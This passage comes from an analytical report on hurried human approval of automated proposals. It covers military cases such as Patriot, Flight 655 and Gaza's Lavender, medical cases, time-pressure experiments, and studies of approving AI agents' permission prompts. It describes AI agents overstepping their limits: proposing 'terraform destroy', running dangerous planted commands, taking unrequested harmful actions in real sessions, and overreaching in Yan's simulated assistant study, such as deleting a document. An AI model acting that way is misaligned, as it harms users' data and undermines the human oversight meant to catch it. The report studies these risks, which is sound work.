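The US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then imposed a much stricter safeguard by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more accidents, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. In his view, the decision removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one.

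### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's computer had the right data, which distinguishes this case from the Patriot accidents, though in all of them a hurried crew using a computerised weapon system mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat.

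The Vincennes used Aegis, a combat system that combined radar tracking, displays and missile control. Like Patriot, it was rule-based automation. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to make that judgement, and they made two serious mistakes, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

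An operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. His equipment kept checking for identification codes near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He picked up a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. The airliner was sending a different kind of code, which any aircraft can use. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the identification.

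The crew also got the altitude wrong. The airliner climbed steadily, and the ship's recordings put it at 12,950 feet when the first missile was launched. In the last half minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer reported that it was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on as fact. He could have seen the climb on the readout in front of him, but he testified that he had relied on people he knew and had no reason to doubt them.

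Two navy medical experts studied the crew's behaviour and suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it. The petty officer was already sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he had confused range with altitude or read out ranges that others took for altitudes, but they could not determine what had happened.

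The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, one of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that equipment fell over in the control room. Captain Will Rogers first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats. He had refused his adviser's request to fire on the aircraft at 20 miles. The large displays he used could not show altitude in real time.

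Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was heading for the ship, had left a military airfield and did not answer warnings. The evidence cannot show who was right, because the reports of a descent came just as the aircraft neared ten miles, where Rogers believed he could wait no longer. Both men were judging officers of their own armed forces, and the investigators had no access to the airliner's flight recorder.

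Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. The accident is outside the pattern because people made the wrong proposal. It also calls for nearly the opposite remedy from the one the Patriot crews needed, which was more reason to question their computer. The adviser on the Vincennes needed to look at his computer. A general rule to trust machines less in a crisis would not have helped Flight 655 and could make a similar accident more likely.

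### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known recent claims about hurried approval in war rest on much weaker evidence. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system they said the Israeli army had used to select people to kill in Gaza. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. According to Dawn, the officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

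By their account, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. Scores like these usually come from a trained model, though nobody outside the army can inspect this one. In an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024), one officer said that human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

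Checking a target's sex would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it could not show whether a man was a militant. The officers said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that means one in ten people on the list were not militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 non-militants. If most of those were men, checking their sex would remove very few of them.

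The length of the list could also explain the haste. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take roughly three years. To use a list this long quickly, an army has to assign many more analysts or accept very short reviews. The time pressure would be sustained, whereas the Patriot crew had a single minute.

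The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

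The two accounts of review could both be accurate, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, also finds them partly consistent and asks whether anyone vets a target again after it is identified and before the strike. The accounts do conflict about what the system is, since a database for cross-referencing records is very different from a program that scores people.

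Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. Neither side has supplied records that could be used to check them, such as how long each review took, how many names analysts rejected, or what the system displayed. The claims are more credible coming from six officers than from one anonymous source, but the officers' agreement can't establish how common the 20-second review was.

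Even if the officers' accounts are entirely true, the case may not fit the pattern. According to the investigation, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen somebody. If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, they chose to risk wrongful deaths. The test excludes accidents of that kind, though they are no less serious. An analyst who believed the system was nearly always right would be closer to the pattern than commanders who knew its error rate.

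### Medicine

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that ran on rule-based software, caused one of medicine's best-known automation accidents. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after the machine's frequent stoppages. The machine had already given the patient a massive overdose, and it now gave him another. He died months later. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accident in 1993.

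The operator accepted a specific next step, and the screen made that step look reasonable. But nothing suggests that she was short of time. She had learned from many harmless stoppages that pressing the key was safe, which makes this a case of approval fatigue. The patient was in pain and trying to get up, which was the best evidence against continuing, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

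Accidents with systems that recommend a diagnosis or a treatment are harder to judge. The patient is already ill, so an investigator has to show that a different decision would have led to a better outcome. The clinician may also have reached the same conclusion before seeing the recommendation, in which case accepting it changed nothing. To show that a clinician approved a harmful recommendation in a hurry, a hospital would need a record of what the system displayed, what the clinician had planned before seeing it, and how long the review took. If a system gives no warning and a nurse therefore does nothing, the harm may be just as great, but the case is of a different kind because the nurse had no proposal to approve. Experiments with pathologists avoid much of this uncertainty because the researchers know the right answer in advance.

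### The cases compared

The table adds Grigorev's database for comparison. For Gaza, it gives the officers' claims, which the Israeli military disputes.

| Case | System | Proposal | Time available | Evidence missed | Possibility of reversal | Fit with the five-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot; rule-based | Fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile | About 1 minute | A changing flight path; wider air traffic, which the crew could not see | Abort before impact; none afterwards | Strong, but the form of acceptance is unclear |
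| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot; rule-based | Fire at a supposed ballistic missile | Short; exact time unknown | Signs that the track was false | Abort before impact; none afterwards | Fails: nobody knowingly accepted |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Aegis; rule-based | None from the system; the crew reported an attacking F-14 | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | The climb on the adviser's own readout | None after impact | Fails: people made the wrong proposal |
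| Gaza target lists | Lavender; reportedly AI | People to attack | About 20 seconds each | The intelligence behind each name | None after a strike | Unverified; fails if commanders accepted the error rate |
| Therac-25, 1986 | Treatment software; rule-based | Continue the treatment | No known limit | The patient's distress | None | Fails: fatigue without known time pressure |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Claude Code; trained model | Run "terraform destroy" | No known limit | The contents of the state file | AWS restored the data after about 24 hours | Close, but time pressure is unproven |

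## What time pressure does to people who review AI advice

None of these cases can show whether the same person would have decided better with more time. Researchers can test this by giving people similar decisions with and without a time limit, along with AI advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. The results of such experiments don't support a simple rule that hurried people trust AI more.

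### Three effects and how researchers measure them

Time pressure could make people follow wrong advice more often, make their errors larger when they do follow it, or make them faster without making their decisions worse. An experiment can show one of these effects without the others, so each needs its own measure.

The simplest way to measure how often people follow wrong advice is to count how often their answer matches the AI's when the AI is wrong. Researchers call this overreliance, but the count includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter method is to record each person's answer before they see the advice, then count only the cases where wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Medical researchers call such a case a negative consultation.

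When the answer is a quantity, such as a dose or a percentage, the size of the error matters, so researchers measure how far a person's answer is from the truth. They also measure her reliance on the advice, from 0 if she kept her own estimate to 1 if she adopted the AI's. If her first estimate was 20%, the AI's estimate was 40% and she settled on 30%, her reliance was 0.5. High reliance isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice may be good.

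Researchers compare speed and accuracy to find out whether people decide faster without becoming less accurate. They usually average over all decisions, which can hide a few very bad ones.

### The pathology experiment

Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, so if a pathologist overestimates the percentage, doctors may trust a negative result from a sample that contained too little.

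In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave this task to 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI, then two weeks later estimated it in the same images with an AI prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

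The second round produced 560 AI-supported assessments. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 assessments, the experts switched from their earlier judgement to the AI's side of that line. This corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times. The 38 negative consultations are about 7% of all the assessments, and 19 occurred under the countdown and 19 without it.

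The even split is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rough calculation that treats the assessments as independent can't rule out a true rise or fall of about four percentage points, more than half of the 7%. The researchers say they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The rate must have been higher among assessments where the AI was wrong. But the experts might have changed some answers without any advice, because estimates of this kind vary and two weeks had passed. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI advice, so it can't show how many of the changes the advice caused. Earlier studies in other medical fields found similar rates, between 6% and 11%.

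The final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 negative consultations with a countdown, compared with 19.4 in the 19 without one. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because they had so few cases. The errors varied widely, and by a rough calculation the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily have produced the gap.

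The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI is firmer because it draws on all the assessments. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown. The rise was small but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that size. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI prediction of 40% would end up at about 31% under the countdown instead of 30%.

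Both papers report the same experiment, since each describes 31 experts who started and 28 who finished, the same 20 images, the same two-week gap and the same countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same data and reports 0.48 and 0.54 after leaving out assessments in which all three figures were identical. The agreement between the three papers on these results therefore counts as one finding from 28 people.

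The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 with no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Hurried experts with the AI therefore did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. Yet at the 25% line, the AI led experts to change more judgements from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average error.

The experts felt about as confident with the countdown as without it, rating their confidence at 3.63 and 3.65 out of 5, respectively. Asking reviewers whether they are confident is therefore unlikely to reveal that they are relying more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

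### Advice before or after a first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether the timing of AI advice matters. Online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of the puzzles, an acceptable but second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw this advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mixture that included puzzles with no advice, and a fourth group never got advice.

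In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. The timers recommended 60 seconds per puzzle but did not force anyone to stop. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers were not a reliable comparison.

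The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, with or without timers. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. The score gives full marks for the best medicine and half marks for the second-best.

| Advice | Overreliance, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
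| Shown first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| Shown after a first answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |
| Random mixture | 50% → 44% | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% |
| None | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |

When the advice came first, time pressure clearly raised overreliance. It also cut the time per puzzle almost in half, while the average score fell by only three points. Overreliance can rise with so small a drop in score because the AI was usually right. A hurried person who copies the AI gains on the puzzles where it gives the best answer, which makes up for most of what she loses on the others.

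Half of the recommendations counted in the 59% were for a medicine that worked but wasn't the best one, so the figure is not an estimate of how often hurried people would approve a harmful action.

People who often followed bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles with timers, the people who relied most on the AI scored 55% when they saw its advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Others gained little accuracy from answering first and took longer. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

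Time pressure can also make people rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, in which people gave a first answer and then saw the AI's advice. Shortening the time for the first answer had no consistent effect, but shortening the time for reconsidering it usually reduced reliance on the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support in emergency medicine, cites a finding that people accepted more AI recommendations when they had more time to decide, though this finding may come from Cao's study.

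A plausible explanation is that hurried people choose whatever takes the least effort, which is to keep an answer they have just given or, if they see the advice first, to accept the advice. The pathologists fit this explanation, because their own estimates were two weeks old and the AI's figure was on the screen. An engineer facing an approval prompt is in a similar position, since she usually has no answer of her own yet.

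### Time limits and the fear of losing money

Haduong and Smith (2024) compared two kinds of pressure in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do barely better than chance. Each participant judged 24 reviews, answering once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterward. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews.

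For a third of the reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another third, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw the AI's answer alone, another saw it with the relevant words highlighted, and a third group saw it with a written explanation from a chatbot.

The time limit made participants rush more than they needed to. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 without a limit, and their accuracy fell slightly. The clearest harm was in the group with written explanations, who became less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong and to fix a wrong answer when the AI was right.

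People in this group seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. More trust in the AI can't explain both changes, because it would have led them to accept more of its correct advice too. The results for the other groups were less clear, and a statistical model across all groups showed no definite effect of pressure on how often people accepted correct advice.

The threat of losing money made participants spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Haduong and Smith had expected it to improve. The task may explain part of this result, since extra time helps little when people don't know what to look for.

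### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since studied related questions but have not repeated these experiments. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), Zhi, Kumar and Lee gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only near the end and some not at all.

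People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when both groups had 10 minutes. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents than those who began alone. This supports the idea that AI helps people who have too little time to do the work themselves. It also suggests that extra time most helps people who begin by thinking for themselves, since those who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes.

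The researchers measured the quality of essays and did not plant wrong recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show whether haste makes people accept wrong advice. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups. Like the pathologists, the participants could not tell how the conditions had affected them.

Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment is therefore still the main evidence for the rise in overreliance they found when advice was shown first. The pathologists' greater reliance under the countdown is consistent with that rise, but their study used a different task and measure.

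### Pressure that lasts for hours

The people in these experiments were under time pressure for only minutes at a time. The pathologists judged ten images per timed round, which takes less than two minutes if they keep to the limit. Swaroop and colleagues' longest timed session lasted 20 minutes. An engineer on call may spend a whole night on one outage, and these experiments don't show whether she is more likely to approve a harmful proposal in the tenth hour than in the first.

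The people who stayed fast after the timers disappeared had apparently formed a habit. If the same happens in a long incident, an engineer who starts approving quickly during the worst hour may continue after the urgency has passed. But the experiment followed people for only a few five-minute blocks, so it can't show how long such a habit lasts.

Workload may matter separately from time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that earlier research mostly links automation bias to people doing several tasks at once, although the bias also appears in single tasks, perhaps when the AI's output is hard to check. Engineers in a long outage often have both problems, since they are answering messages while reviewing commands whose effects they can't see.

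Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists' real deadlines come from the number of samples waiting, and that lack of sleep and physical condition add to their stress. A countdown on each image reproduces none of these conditions. It is closer to the single minute the Patriot crew had than to the long target lists Israeli officers described.

Software practitioners report approving in haste, and people tend to block fewer requests after many prompts. Neither finding shows whether long shifts make reviewers worse at catching bad proposals, because repetition can wear people down in an afternoon. Fatigue could make an engineer accept more, but ten hours of work on the same fault could also teach her enough about the system to notice a bad proposal. To separate these effects, researchers would have to plant equally difficult harmful proposals early and late in a long shift and compare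 the tired engineers with rested colleagues who had the same information.

### From test tasks to production

Hurried people follow wrong advice more often when they see it before forming their own view. Of the findings, this is the most likely to hold in production, where approval prompts also show people the proposal first. The size of the effect will probably be different in real work, and there are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller one.

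Two differences suggest that haste could do more harm in production than in the experiments. The AI in the experiments was wrong often enough for careful participants to notice, but an agent in production may make hundreds of sound proposals before a harmful one, and the engineer learns from each one that accepting is safe. The puzzles also put all the information on the screen, so participants could check the advice by thinking. An engineer often has to look elsewhere (Grigorev would have had to open the state file), and a check that takes several minutes is easier to skip than one that takes ten seconds. Expertise could reduce the harm, because an engineer knows her own systems better than an online worker knows alien medicine, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

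There is little good evidence that people judge AI advice better when the consequences are real. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly. If anything, they tended to follow wrong advice more. Haduong and Smith's participants also slowed down without improving. Losing 80 cents is very different from losing a company's database, so neither experiment shows how people behave when they fear the result. But both are a reason not to assume that fear will make a hurried reviewer accurate.

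The growth in the size of the pathologists' errors, even if it is real, applies only to some production decisions. A reviewer can only approve or reject the deletion of a volume, however much she trusts the agent. If she approves it, the damage depends on what the volume held, not on how hurried she was. The size of the error matters more when she can adjust a number, such as the amount of a payment or how many days of old records to delete. In those cases, a hurried reviewer might settle closer to the agent's figure than she otherwise would.

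The result managers would most like to apply is that people can decide faster with little loss, but it is also the result that transfers worst to irreversible actions. In the puzzles, every mistake counted the same, so the average score was a fair measure. Mistakes in approving irreversible actions can differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose time pressure saves 35 seconds on each approval, as it did in the puzzles with advice shown first. Over 1,000 approvals, that is just under ten hours. If the haste also causes one additional harmful approval, and five people each spend two eight-hour days repairing the damage, the repair takes 80 hours, far more than the time saved, even if the company recovers all the data.

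## How often people approve harmful requests from AI agents

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, put the figure at 97%. If most requests are safe, careful users should approve most of them, so these high rates don't necessarily mean that people aren't reading the prompts. To measure how often people approve harmful requests, researchers need to know which requests were harmful.

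### What an approval rate can't show

Imagine two engineers who each answer 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. Each refuses 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. The first refuses all ten harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, which gives an unsafe approval rate of 0%. The second refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all ten harmful ones, which gives an unsafe approval rate of 100%.

The overall approval rate also shows little about irreversible actions, because they are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If permission prompts included the same share, a user could refuse every irreversible action, approve everything else and still have an approval rate of 99.2%. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests, almost four times that share. Nothing suggests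 that they refuse the irreversible ones, but the approval rate doesn't show whether they do.

The 0.8% figure is rough. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool requests from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude classified the requests, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Some of the requests may have come from simulations with no real-world effects.

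Counting single requests also gives a lot of weight to agents that work in many small steps, such as repeated file edits. The share of tasks that include an irreversible step could therefore be much higher than the share of requests. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 250 requests in an evening would take two irreversible actions on average. Most of these would do no harm, since they include actions that a company usually wants, such as sending emails to its customers.

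Anthropic has a better argument that users are inattentive. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they are clearly willing to say no. This gap makes inattention plausible but doesn't show how common it is, because a plan also gives users more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach, but she would rarely have that reason to reject a request to run tests.

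The approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Recent versions start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

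Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% between March and August, perhaps because users grew careless, the agent made better requests, or Anthropic changed how it counted them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. They approved 30.1% of these changes in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, while their comments became fewer and shorter. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

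Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this. But they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that approving more of it would be rational if it had improved. The shorter comments fit either explanation, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

Planting known errors avoids this problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for checking human oversight, because missing a planted error is direct evidence of poor judgement. The method works only if reviewers can't tell which requests are planted.

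### The planted-command study

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default, it tested how often people approve dangerous commands. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

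Of the 1,053 testers, 910 (86.4%) approved the unsafe command and 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers blocked only six of the commands that the reviewer allowed, and the other 110 got past both.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

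If an agent makes ten dangerous proposals to people who block 13.6% of such proposals, about 8.6 will run on average. If each decision is independent of the others, there is about a 23% chance that all ten run. At the 17% block rate from early in sessions, about 8.3 would run on average, and at the 5% rate from late in sessions, about 9.5. Long sessions lowered the block rate, but most of the dangerous commands would have run even if every tester had been fresh.

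People who approve harmful requests would have normal-looking approval rates. If an engineer answered 100 prompts every working day and one in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), she would see ten dangerous proposals among 100,000 prompts in 1,000 working days, or roughly four years. Blocking all ten instead of only one would lower her approval rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

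### How far the 13.6% applies to real work

The main reason for caution about the 13.6% figure is that engineers in production may not behave as the testers did. Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 1,053 testers, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, and they could reasonably assume that approving a deletion in an environment built for a study would do no lasting damage. An engineer who sees the same command in her company's production account has more reason to stop and is more likely to recognise what it would delete. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than people usually are at work. These effects work in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is larger.

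The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike many of the proposals that have caused real losses. The danger in Grigorev's "terraform destroy", for example, was hidden in a file. Testers who missed an obvious threat would probably have missed a hidden one too.

The drop from 17% to 5% is between different groups of testers, because each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company decided when to show it or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts. If fast clickers reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers, part of the drop would be due to this difference between the groups rather than to tiredness. Habit is still a likely cause, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

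Another missing figure is how often the testers refused safe requests. Without it, nobody can tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all requests. If the testers refused safe requests at a similar rate, after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to block a dangerous command than a harmless one.

Anthropic also had an interest in a poor result for human reviewers, because it supports the company's decision that Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals by default. The study appeared in the announcement of that decision, which also promotes the extra work that users complete in auto mode. Anthropic did publish the raw counts and describe the basic method, so the result deserves some weight, but an independent team should repeat the study with engineers working on systems they know.

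Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

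Those percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often people approve unsafe actions. Even in a session with manual approval, a harmful action may have run without a prompt because an earlier rule allowed it. Users also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for important production changes, those sessions would include more serious harm even if people reviewed every request well. The data do show that harmful actions happen in real sessions where a person is supposed to be approving them.

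### Yan's study of everyday tasks

People who don't work in software are also starting to approve agents' actions in their email, shopping and bank accounts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 adults in the United States without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and dealing with paperwork after a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

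Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had help from an AI model, which allowed eight of the actions automatically and passed on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones.
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then decided only on the actions for which their rule was "ask".

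All three groups saw the same plain description of an action, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants who reviewed every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each.

The table shows what share of the people who received a prompt for each overreaching action approved it.

| Overreaching action | Reviewed every action | AI model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
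|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
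| All prompts for overreaching actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some overreach is harmless. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and many real travellers would be too. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate among people who reviewed everything from 40.3% to 32.4%. But about a third of them approved permanently deleting a work document that nobody had asked the assistant to delete, after reading a description that made this clear. This kind of approval leads to the accidents this report describes, though the participants had no deadline and lost nothing real.

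The higher approval rate in the last row may reflect who was asked, so it doesn't prove that setting rules makes people approve more. The people who reviewed everything, and those with help from the AI model, received prompts for all seven overreaching actions, while the people with rules received prompts only for actions they had assigned to "ask". Ten of the 35 chose "never" for private information, for example, which blocked those actions automatically, so they were not asked about them. These may well have been the people most likely to refuse, and leaving them out would raise the approval rate even if the rules had no effect on anyone's judgement.

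The 35 people with rules faced 245 overreaching actions. They received prompts for 199 and approved 133 of those (66.8%). Their "never" rules blocked another 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. If the blocked actions count as refusals and the allowed ones as approvals, the approval rate falls to 60.4%, still well above the 40.3% among people who reviewed everything.

That last comparison is fairer because it includes every overreaching action for every person. After adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more for the group with rules to even out the numbers. Among people in the first, randomized round, the gap was 25 points. This is reasonable evidence that the design with rules, as a whole, let more overreach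 through. It doesn't show why, because the groups differed both in how many prompts they saw and in whether they had set rules.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant made its request. Before the simulated day began, Yan had also asked participants about some of the specific actions. In 56 cases, someone with rules was later prompted to approve an overreaching action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Approval in the moment is therefore weak evidence of what a person wanted, which matters for anyone who later has to judge whether an action served that person's aims.

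### Why the rates differ so much

People approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. In Yan's study, they approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions when they reviewed everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompt designs and found an unsafe approval rate of 55.0% with a conventional prompt. The three studies used different people and tasks, so their results can't be combined into a single unsafe approval rate.

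The studies differed in how often harmful requests appeared, which probably matters a great deal. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach. People who see a bad request every few minutes learn to expect another. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, which is closer to a normal working day. The lower approval rates may therefore make human review look better than it would be in practice. Yan's participants also had plain descriptions of what each action would do, whereas an engineer often sees only a command.

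### What practitioners say they do

Software practitioners describe their own reviewing more favourably. Of the 115 people who took Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Of those, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. The percentages total more than 100% because some people chose more than one answer.

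A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, and said there were too many to go through.

Among practitioners, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain wider access more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. If they behave as they say, the 97% approval rate understates how careful people are with dangerous requests, because it mostly reflects routine ones.

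Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have prompted extra care, which is a reason to doubt the practitioners' account. But the practitioners were describing their own projects, where they have something to lose, so both results could be accurate. The survey's participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online groups, so they may care more about permissions than most users do.

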